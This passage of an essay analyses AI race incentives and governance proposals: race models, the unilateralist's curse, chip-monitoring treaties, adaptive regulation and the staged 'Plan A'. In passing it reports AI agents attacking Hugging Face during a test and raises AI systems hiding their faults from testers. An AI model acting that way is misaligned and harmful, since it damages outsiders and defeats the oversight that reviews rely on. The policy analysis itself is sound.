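It also assumes that the firm's owners can lose only money. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too, and fear of that might restrain them where the law does not. But competition can lead people to take even this risk.

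### A race in which a disaster ruins everyone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that all lose everything in a disaster. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
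3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

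The calculation is simplest when every team knows how capable the others are. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s* and the runner-up is less capable by Δ. The runner-up can catch up only by reducing its own safety to *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when:

*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader chose a higher safety level, *s*, the runner-up would overtake it. When the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses an *s* of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it can choose an *s* of 0.6.

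The authors' formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *µ* | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, and if it cuts them when it would have won anyway, it makes its own AI more dangerous for nothing. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners, because doing so may decide the race. The last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception to the general pattern, because teams there are safer knowing everyone's capability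 than knowing only their own.

This conflicts with decentralists' usual expectation that more information leads to better decisions. It is also a problem for Plan A, which would make companies publish their research so that rivals can catch up. As the leader's advantage Δ shrinks towards zero, so does its room for safety precautions. Transparency without enforced limits could therefore make the race more dangerous.

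According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would have the United States and China set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together at the same rate. A company already at the ceiling would gain nothing by cutting corners, such as by rushing towards systems whose reasoning people can't read. But a government that adopted Plan A's transparency without the ceiling could end up with something worse than today's secrecy.

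Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects, and reducing the number of teams through mergers. Profit-sharing would also lower enmity, *e*, because losers who receive part of the prize lose less when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same race model to study a promise by companies to share extraordinary profits. Even without anyone designing an endgame, halving enmity in the table's two-team race cuts the danger from 42 to 23 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities.

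The model assumes that the teams know the risk exactly and calculate perfectly. Real people may not behave this way, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar tendency. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and took their opponent's previous choices into account. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. The researchers concluded that competition can cause safety failures even when nobody underestimates the risk. However, the participants were playing a game, and might have been more careful with their lives at stake.

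Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), dispute that racing is in a country's interest. Supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring smaller benefits than people think, and makes opponents more likely to race too.

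Whether they are right depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a country values winning at 1, sharing the benefits at 0.6 and a disaster at 0. If its rival holds back, racing alone beats sharing only when the chance of disaster is below 40 percent. A country that thinks the risk is higher should hold back for as long as its rival does. Two such countries need only reassure each other that they will hold back. If countries race because they underestimate the danger, the problem is a lack of knowledge.

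### When nobody is selfish

Careful developers can also cause a disaster if they disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe.

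Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why such disagreement is dangerous. Suppose several developers could each release a system, all of them want what is best for everyone, and the release would in fact do harm, with a value of −1. Each developer's estimate contains a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a probability *p* of about 16 percent of wrongly thinking the release is good. The chance that at least one of *N* developers goes ahead is:

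*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With four developers this is about 50 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent. The developers are neither selfish nor biased on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

Markets often benefit when one optimist can act alone. One optimist at Sony was enough to discover that people wanted the Walkman, and if he had been wrong, Sony would have paid for most of the mistake. Thomas Austin expected little harm when he had European rabbits brought to Australia in 1859, but they destroyed large areas of farmland, most of which belonged to other people.

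Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should share their evidence, vote, or act only if the benefits look large. For example, if an initiative's value is as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of 1, each of four people should act only if they estimate its value to be above 1. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves in this way. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 set guidelines for resuming the research.

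*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such conformity. Bostrom and his colleagues had conceded that conformity might not have helped on balance, since much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. But they suggested that people may remember the dissidents' successes better than their failures, and that strong pressure to conform used to restrain unilateral action. The historical record is also less relevant to a one-shot risk, because most of those dissidents could do only limited damage if they were wrong.

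The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when every party has to agree, because one mistaken party can block a good treaty. If a treaty's true value is 1, and each party's estimate of it has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that at least one party wrongly judges the treaty harmful and rejects it is 29 percent with two parties and 82 percent with ten. This is a reason to begin with the United States and China, as Plan A does, instead of waiting for a large coalition.

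Bostrom described the underlying political problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

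- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting illegally.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are involved.
- People and states have many different motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A discovery process can produce a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it as easily as it can produce a beneficial one, and people can't uninvent it. Bostrom calls such a technology a "black ball" and considers it an open question whether one is possible.

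For AI, the lack of global coordination is the most pressing problem at present, because training a leading model takes a huge data centre that is hard to hide. Alexander warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers. Controlling it would then require far more policing of individuals, with the dangers that emergency powers bring.

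### What AI companies have done

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies have kept building more powerful systems. The incentive diagnosis predicts this, though one would also expect it if the three leaders thought the risk was real but small enough to accept.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped this promise and made pausing depend on whether it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the race model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A defender of the change could say that if the most careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would build the first superintelligence. That may be true, but then a company's concern for safety can't solve the problem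 while its rivals continue.

Incentives don't fully determine what AI developers do. OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, even though no treaty required its rivals to do the same. But a developer gives up much less by pausing briefly after a public embarrassment than by pausing for a long time before anything has gone wrong.

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok is more confident in markets. Zvi quotes him as granting that externalities exist but proposing, as a rule of thumb, that something nobody is willing to pay for is probably not very important. Zvi answers that a lack of market demand is a poor guide to importance. He adds that if someone can explain the lack of demand, for example by pointing to an externality, there is probably an opportunity to do some good.

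Leaded petrol illustrates the difference. For decades most drivers chose it because each driver's share of the harm was tiny. Their unwillingness to pay for unleaded petrol was poor evidence of how much lead was harming children.

Tabarrok's argument about safety research is better. He expects companies to keep making AI systems easier to control because customers want systems that do what they are told. This incentive should work for faults that customers notice and care about, but it works less well for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not the customer in the test that led to the attack.

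### Liability, insurance and permits

Even if incentives are the problem, governments may not need a designed endgame to correct them. The simplest remedy, making companies pay for the harm they cause, would not deter the firm in the worked example. It already expects to lose everything it owns if there is a catastrophe and goes ahead anyway, and no court could collect the other $999 trillion of the harm.

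Courts could instead impose large penalties for near misses, as the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed. Suppose hurrying also brings a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that could have been catastrophic. A penalty of just over $900 billion for that accident would cancel the firm's expected profit of $90 billion. The firm is worth slightly more than the penalty, so it could in principle pay. But a judge would have to recognise the near miss and be willing to almost bankrupt one of the world's largest companies over harm that never happened.

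Compulsory insurance would make the firm pay before the disaster. At a 1 percent risk, full cover would cost at least $10 trillion, and the firm would give up the race. But no insurer could provide it, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together have less than $1 trillion in capital. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in 1957, when Congress limited the liability of nuclear operators because private insurers wouldn't cover the full cost of a serious accident.

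Tradable permits require less money and, in some respects, less knowledge. When Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in 1990, regulators had to set the total but not how much each station cut. Stations that could cut emissions cheaply did so and sold their spare permits to others. Governments could issue permits for AI training in the same way. The method is compatible with Plan A, which, according to Krier, relies on permit revenue to pay for its benefits.

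Officials would still need information to apply any of these measures. In the example, a tax equal to the expected damage would be $100 billion at a risk of 0.01 percent and $100 trillion at a risk of 10 percent, and nobody knows where in that range the true figure lies. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when officials are unsure what a restriction will cost, they usually do better to fix a quantity than a price if damage rises steeply beyond a certain point. A catastrophe from AI might fit this description, but officials would still have to guess where that point was. Hayek's objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because officials no longer have to run the industry but must still estimate its dangers.

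Domestic rules also wouldn't end the race between countries. If American law made hurrying expensive only for American companies, Chinese companies could keep hurrying. In Plan A's scenario, the US government fears this and doesn't slow down until it has a deal with China.

Plan A would change incentives partly by making it less profitable to be first. The AI Futures Project says that making companies publish their research would dramatically cut their profits. If being first were worth $5 billion instead of $100 billion, the firm in the example would stop without being told to, because its expected loss of $10 billion would exceed the gain. Krier objects that the plan deliberately weakens commercial incentives and property rights. Smaller profits would also discourage useful inventions, and the plan would need some other way to pay for them.

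### The planners' own incentives

Governments and regulators have interests too, and one commenter on Plan A warned that those carrying it out might therefore switch to a similar plan that gives them more power. The commenter saw no reason for China, for example, to prefer Plan A to the same plan without its privacy protections, and thought only a very alert public could insist on those protections.

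A member of the Plan A team replied that power can be concentrated to different degrees, and that several governments sharing control would be much better than a single dictator. They argued that some of those governments would still be democracies, because transparency makes secret power grabs harder. This is a reasonable argument for preferring Plan A to a race, but it does not show that governments would keep the protections.

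The plan could also give voters a strong financial interest in allowing more computing power, even if safety researchers wanted to wait. In its scenario, every American receives a dividend that is tied to the amount of computing power and rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

Mutually assured compute destruction has a similar problem. Another critic points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain by destroying everyone's chips, for reasons unrelated to safety. The critic complains that the planners reject competition between companies because of its bad incentives but don't work out what incentives the governments replacing it would have.

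Krier expects these incentives to turn the race between companies into a more dangerous race between states. The AI Futures Project answers that under its plan countries would have the means to slow down when they saw danger. In the race model, when all the teams know one another's capabilities, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45 percent chance of disaster, and two teams with an enmity of 1 have a 42 percent chance. This suggests that replacing several rival companies with two hostile governments would do little to reduce the risk unless each government could check what the other was doing and stop it from cutting corners.

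## How much knowledge it takes to prevent one catastrophe

Planners argue that preventing one named harm takes far less knowledge than running an economy. Inspectors still need to know what to look for to catch a rival government cutting corners. A government that bans arsenic in drinking water has to know that arsenic is poisonous and how to test for it, but it doesn't have to know what people will do with the water. If stopping the premature creation of superintelligence is a task of this kind, planners may know enough to do it.

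### Concrete evils and general rules

Popper's preference for piecemeal reform supports this reply. In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 lecture, he argued that reformers should start with concrete evils, for example by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or building hospitals to fight epidemics. He thought people could agree about such evils because they could see them or listen to the people who suffered from them. Ideals exist only in the imagination, so people who disagree about them have little evidence to appeal to and may turn to force.

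MIRI's draft treaty also has the modest aim that Popper recommended, preventing a single evil. But Popper meant evils that people were already suffering, and he expected them to agree about those. Nobody has yet suffered from a superintelligence, so Krier and Yudkowsky can't settle their disagreement about it by observing one.

Hayek explained why a prohibition can work even if its author knows little. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he compared general rules to a highway code, and commands to orders telling people where to drive. Whoever writes a highway code needs to know how collisions happen, but not where anyone is going, because each driver supplies that knowledge. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he added that most rules of just conduct are prohibitions, which apply to everyone and leave people free to pursue their own aims.

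A limit on the size of a training run, the computation that produces an AI model, is much like a speed limit. It is the same for everyone and leaves developers to decide what to build. A cap on the number of chips in the world is closer to the quantity controls Hayek opposed, because someone has to decide who gets the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft, includes both. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and let the United States and China cap yearly world production of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

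### Three aims compared

| Aim | What officials must know | Who knows it now | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocate AI across an economy | What each user could do with AI, and what else the same chips could do | Millions of users, who each know a small part; some of it nobody knows until someone tries | Constantly, as prices, needs and products change |
| License safe systems | Whether each system would do serious harm in use | Developers and testers, in part; perhaps nobody, if a system hides its faults | With every new model or training method |
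| Prohibit training beyond a limit: enforcing the limit | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Chipmakers, data-centre operators and intelligence agencies | Over the few years that a chip lasts, if governments track new chips and transfers |
| Prohibit training beyond a limit: setting the limit | How much training is dangerous | Nobody | By a factor of about three a year, at the past rate of progress in algorithms |

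Enforcing a limit takes the least knowledge, and developers already have much of it. They used to publish it. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described in detail how it had trained GPT-3, according to the blog Noahpinion.

A licensing office would have a harder job because it would have to judge each system separately. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would rise from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030.

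Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict what an AI system can do, but no one can confidently predict a system's abilities before training. They instead limit the computation used to train it, and because nobody knows where to set that limit, they choose a low number to be safe. Their limit is a third of the computation that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it.

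Caution can partly replace knowledge. Planners who don't know exactly where the danger starts can set a low limit, much as someone who doesn't know exactly where a minefield begins can stay well away from it. But lowering the limit also prevents additional useful inventions, and nobody can list them in advance, just as nobody could have measured demand for the Walkman before it existed. Planners therefore have to judge that avoiding the danger is worth an unknown loss.

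### Finding the chips

Planners' best evidence is about enforcement. The United Nations (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and lists many things that countries might verify about AI, including how a system tends to behave and how much computing went into it. Enforcing a limit on training mainly requires measuring computing, which is much easier than measuring behaviour.

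A few companies control most of the chip supply. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, which makes monitoring harder.

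Large data centres are also hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Their treaty would work as follows:

1. Within 120 days, each country registers every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and moves it to a declared site if it isn't already in one.
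2. Inspectors check what the chips in these sites are doing. Owners can keep running existing AI models.
3. Anyone who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only approved methods.
4. Anyone can carry out smaller training runs without permission.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for Plan A. It estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly in giant data centres and the rest through sales records, according to Astral Codex Ten. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, about 99 percent of AI computing is in large sites that countries could declare. By the same account, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. These are the planners' own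 estimates, and nobody has tested them against a government that was trying to cheat.

Chip smuggling gives some idea of how reliable sales records are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, implying a total of about two million. If China hid 1.5 percent of that total, it would have 30,000 secret chips. The gap between Epoch's low and high estimates is more than 40 times that number.

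Epoch worked from indictments and press investigations. Inspectors with access to Chinese sites could do much better, and might find many of the smuggled chips in large data centres. But they would need help from the Chinese government, which they would also be checking.

The AI Futures Project thinks a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from hidden chips. If progress depended only on computing power, a country with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would take 67 months to do what all of them could do in one month. But algorithms also improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold every year. If that continued and the country kept up with new methods, within four years its 1.5 percent could train models that would have required all the world's chips at the start. The Project's estimate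 therefore depends on governments slowing research as well as finding chips.

### How a narrow ban widens

Better algorithms would also undermine MIRI's limit. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest anyone could keep outside a declared site, would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the cluster would soon need much less time to reach what 10^24 operations can achieve today.

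| Years of further progress | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day |

Soon after the fourth year, people could train such a model without asking anyone's permission. Officials could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and think it would be wrong. They propose to stop the progress instead, so a ban that began with very large training runs has to cover much more:

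- Governments monitor chip factories to prevent a secret supply. They must also approve sales to non-member countries of any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. This technology dates from around 2011, and many of the chips have nothing to do with AI.
- Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips.
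- Officials may enforce these restrictions by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.
- If another approach, such as AI modelled on the brain, seems likely to lead to superintelligence, the restrictions expand to cover it.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the restrictions narrow and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Monitoring even that few scientists would carry some of the dangers of emergency powers.

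Officials would also have to recognise dangerous research before anyone carried it out. The treaty encourages work on particular applications that doesn't advance general capabilities. In 2017, a team at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in a paper mainly about machine translation. An official who read a proposal for this work would probably have classed it as a harmless application. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

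A stricter official could have banned the translation research too, but would then have had to ban a lot of other useful work. To draw the line correctly, officials must know what researchers will discover, which nobody can know in advance. The knowledge objection is therefore strong against plans that require officials to decide which research to allow, though it is weak against plans that only require them to count chips.

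A short halt is therefore easier to defend than a long one. For a few years, governments could rely mostly on what they know about chips, but MIRI wants to be ready for a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end only after alignment researchers had spent years successfully solving problems. Belrose's objection to pauses applies to such a halt, since those researchers could test their methods only on existing models.

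### Monitoring and agreement

In July 2026, Friedman accused the planners of confusing what governments can monitor with what they can agree on. Friedman grants that outsiders can observe large data centres and chip factories more easily than ordinary software development. But monitoring only shows whether a country has broken a rule, and doesn't give that country a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and the balance of power change. The United States and China would also have to agree on who keeps the technological lead and who inspects sites with military links.

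He points out that the planners themselves estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. They also found in their review that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track.

Planners might still know enough to enforce a ban, but this shows that such knowledge wouldn't be enough to bring one about. A simple prohibition might be easier to negotiate than all of Plan A because it has fewer terms. Washington would still find it hard to accept because, as Scher and colleagues admit, their treaty gives up America's lead in AI.

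Friedman would begin with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, notifications and limited access to civilian data centres. MIRI's researchers also propose building up to their treaty in stages. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The 80,000 Hours summary lists first measures governments could take, including chip tracking and a rule that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. The two sides agree more about where to start than about whether a grand bargain could follow.

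### The parts of Plan A that go beyond prevention

Plan A's chip register and its ban on runaway AI research fit this reply well. Both target one danger and leave people to decide what to do with the AI they have. The plan's changing limit on AI capabilities fits less well, because regulators must repeatedly judge how capable a system can safely be. Three other parts of the plan go well beyond preventing one catastrophe.

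The first is a cap on economic growth. Countries would limit themselves to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, the concern is that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, America's economy would become nine times larger relative to China's within a decade, and the two countries might start another arms race. To set the cap well, officials would have to know how much growth each country could manage, how large a gap in growth its rivals would tolerate, and what people would lose by growing more slowly. Permit prices would reveal some of this, but they wouldn't show how much growth was safe.

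The plan would also confine AI-assisted growth to closely monitored special economic zones, so that nobody could secretly turn a technology for curing cancer into a weapon. With almost the whole economy running on AI, officials would have to decide industry by industry what belonged in the zones. In Hayek's example, tin users made such decisions themselves, using knowledge that no official had.

Paying everyone the same citizen's dividend takes little knowledge, and Hayek himself accepted a guaranteed minimum income. But Plan A ties the dividend to computing power, so it would shrink if computing power turned out to be worth much less than the planners forecast. By then, most people would no longer have a job to fall back on.

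The planners propose these measures because allowing AI to reach the level of top human experts would create problems that a prohibition alone wouldn't solve. A halt at today's level would need fewer measures. Kokotajlo expects that the spread of existing AI would still change the world about as much as the internet did, over roughly 20 years. Present institutions have some experience with change on that scale. The reply therefore supports Plan S better than Plan A as a whole.

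### What Krier's biosecurity exception concedes

By making an exception for biosecurity, Krier concedes the principle behind the planners' reply, that governments can sometimes know enough to prevent a harm without planning the rest of society. But governments know much more about pathogens than about superintelligence. Biologists know from experience that smallpox kills. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders against a list of known pathogens and toxins, but no one can draw up a similar list of dangerous superintelligences.

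Biosecurity rules also have to cover more as technology improves. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software used to screen DNA orders often missed them. The software's makers improved it, but some redesigned toxins still got through.

Krier's exception could therefore lead to restrictions on AI itself, because precautions against pathogens might include restricting a model that could help someone make one. Before each model's release, officials would have to find out what it could do. That is a form of licensing, and it requires more knowledge than counting the operations in a training run.

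## Plans that revise themselves

Officials who don't know enough to set the right limit on AI today can still decide now how they will find out and who may change the limit. Planners therefore deny the third premise of the knowledge objection, that a designed endgame replaces trials with steps fixed in advance. They defend an adaptive plan, which specifies in advance what people will monitor, what will trigger a change and who may make it. They concede that the first version of the plan will be wrong in places, so their reply depends on how well the plan's method of correction works.

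### The parts of an adaptive plan

Water engineers have developed much of this idea, because a dike may stand for a century and nobody knows how high the sea will be by then. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, using the Dutch part of the Rhine delta as their example. Planners list the available measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. A dike might be sufficient until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, for instance, and the planners don't have to know whether that will happen in 2060 or 2100. They map the measures that could come next, rather like a metro map, showing where they could switch from one measure to another, and begin with steps that keep several options open.

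An adaptive plan needs five things:

- signals that people agree to watch, such as the height of the sea;
- thresholds at which they will act;
- responses that they have prepared beforehand;
- someone entitled to revise the plan;
- early steps that people can undo, or at least steps that don't rule out the alternatives.

The threshold has to leave time for the response. If a new barrier takes 20 years to build and the sea rises by a centimetre a year, work must start when the water is 20 centimetres below the danger level. AI would need a much wider margin. If capability doubled every four months and governments took a year to respond, they would have to act when systems were one-eighth as capable as the dangerous ones.

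London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. The Environment Agency adopted it in 2012 and revised it in 2023, bringing forward by 15 years, to 2050, the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier.

In a similar practice called planned adaptation, regulators issue a rule together with a duty to collect evidence and reconsider the rule. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for examples in American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few. One was air quality regulation. Since 1977, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. This duty worked partly because outsiders could enforce it. When the agency missed its deadline for airborne particles, the American Lung Association sued, and the review that followed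 produced the first limit on fine particles in 1997.

Holden Karnofsky proposed an AI version, if-then commitments, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, for example, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help. People who disagreed about when such a model would arrive could still agree on what to do if it did. But the early commitments were voluntary, and the companies that made them could revise them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

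### How governments kept revising the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that governments with different interests can tighten a worldwide restriction as they learn. In 1987 they agreed to halve the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the following decade. Scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica only two years earlier and were still investigating its cause. The negotiators therefore wrote a procedure for revision into the treaty:

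1. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. Any government may propose an adjustment to the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers.
3. Governments try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority decides, provided that it includes most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones.
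4. The adjustment then binds every member, including those that opposed it, without a new round of ratification.

Governments soon used the procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996. No one in 1987 had to know that a complete phase-out would be affordable.

Adding a new chemical is harder, because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments didn't agree on an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons until 2016, and the United States ratified it only in 2022. An AI agreement would need such amendments more often, because researchers keep inventing methods that no existing rule covers.

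The treaty also had time to correct mistakes. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although production should have stopped worldwide by 2010. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could survive six years of undetected cheating. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the four years between the treaty's assessments. The ozone procedure could work for AI only if reviews were far more frequent or an agreement had already slowed progress.

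### What a wrong review costs

A plan that allows for revision saves money when the danger turns out to be unreal, but it also gives officials a chance to drop a restriction that they should have kept. Suppose a risk is real with probability 0.3 and would do 100 units of damage. A fixed restriction costs 10 and averts it. A reviewed restriction costs 3 if officials lift it at the review and 10 if they keep it. If the evidence is perfect, the reviewed plan costs on average:

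0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1

That is about half the cost of the fixed plan. (Doing nothing would cost 30.) Now suppose that the review wrongly clears a share *m* of real dangers. Each such mistake costs 103 instead of 10, so the average becomes:

5.1 + 0.3 × 93 × *m* = 5.1 + 27.9*m*

This reaches 10 when *m* is about 18 percent. If officials make that mistake more often, they would do better to keep the restriction and never review it. If they clear everything, the figure for the reviewed plan is 33, which is worse than having no plan.

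The limit of 18 percent depends on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Share of real dangers that reviewers can wrongly clear before the fixed plan is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Reviewers also keep the restriction in half of the harmless cases | 9% |
| The damage would be 1,000 instead of 100 | 1.6% |
| After half of the wrong clearances, officials notice in time and restore the restriction | 35% |

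Reviews are therefore least attractive for the worst risks, unless people can still reverse a mistake. Repeated reviews increase the chance of such a mistake. If each of five reviews has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a real danger, the chance that at least one does so is 23 percent. If an AI system can hide its faults from testers, *m* could also be high without anyone knowing.

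### Plan A stage by stage

According to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, Plan A would begin with a temporary stop. The stages run roughly as follows:

1. Countries declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, while people go on using existing models.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes in data centres that both the United States and China can audit. Companies publish their research.
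3. In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, at the same time and by the same amount.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause near the level of the best human experts and use those systems to study how to make more capable ones safe.
5. Around 2040, if the research succeeds, governments hand over some powers to AI systems.

Throughout these stages, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal.

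In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the designers call the plan "extremely iterative". Private companies would try different ways of aligning their systems, and regulators would set "a low floor" by banning only the most obviously dangerous research practices. The designers also deny that they would create a central planner. In 80,000 Hours' summary, each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

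These claims describe the research well. A company could try a method, fail, publish the result and try another. The terms of the deal would be much harder to change. If the shared ceiling or the siting of data centres turned out to be a mistake, no company or national regulator could correct it alone. The United States and China would have to renegotiate.

The designers quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and compare Plan A to the Normandy landings, which quickly departed from their plan. The comparison leaves out Eisenhower's authority. When the weather turned bad in June 1944, he could postpone the invasion by a day because he commanded all the Allied forces involved. Plan A has no such commander, which protects people from a global dictator but makes the plan slower to revise.

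Writing the plan as a story helped its designers find mistakes. The AI Futures Project calls this method "scenario scrutiny". Trying to describe in detail a world in which a policy succeeds exposes contradictions that a general proposal would hide. The designers say they often had to drop an idea they liked because it conflicted with another part of the plan. The day after publication, team member Thomas Larsen asked for competing scenarios that would test rival plans the same way. Writing a scenario is an easy way to check a plan's consistency, but it can't show how real governments would behave.

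One member of the team has estimated how much good management matters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95 percent chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50 percent if they impose a crude ten-year slowdown, and 20 percent if they don't slow down at all. In the crude version, officials cap computing power for everyone because they can't tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable.

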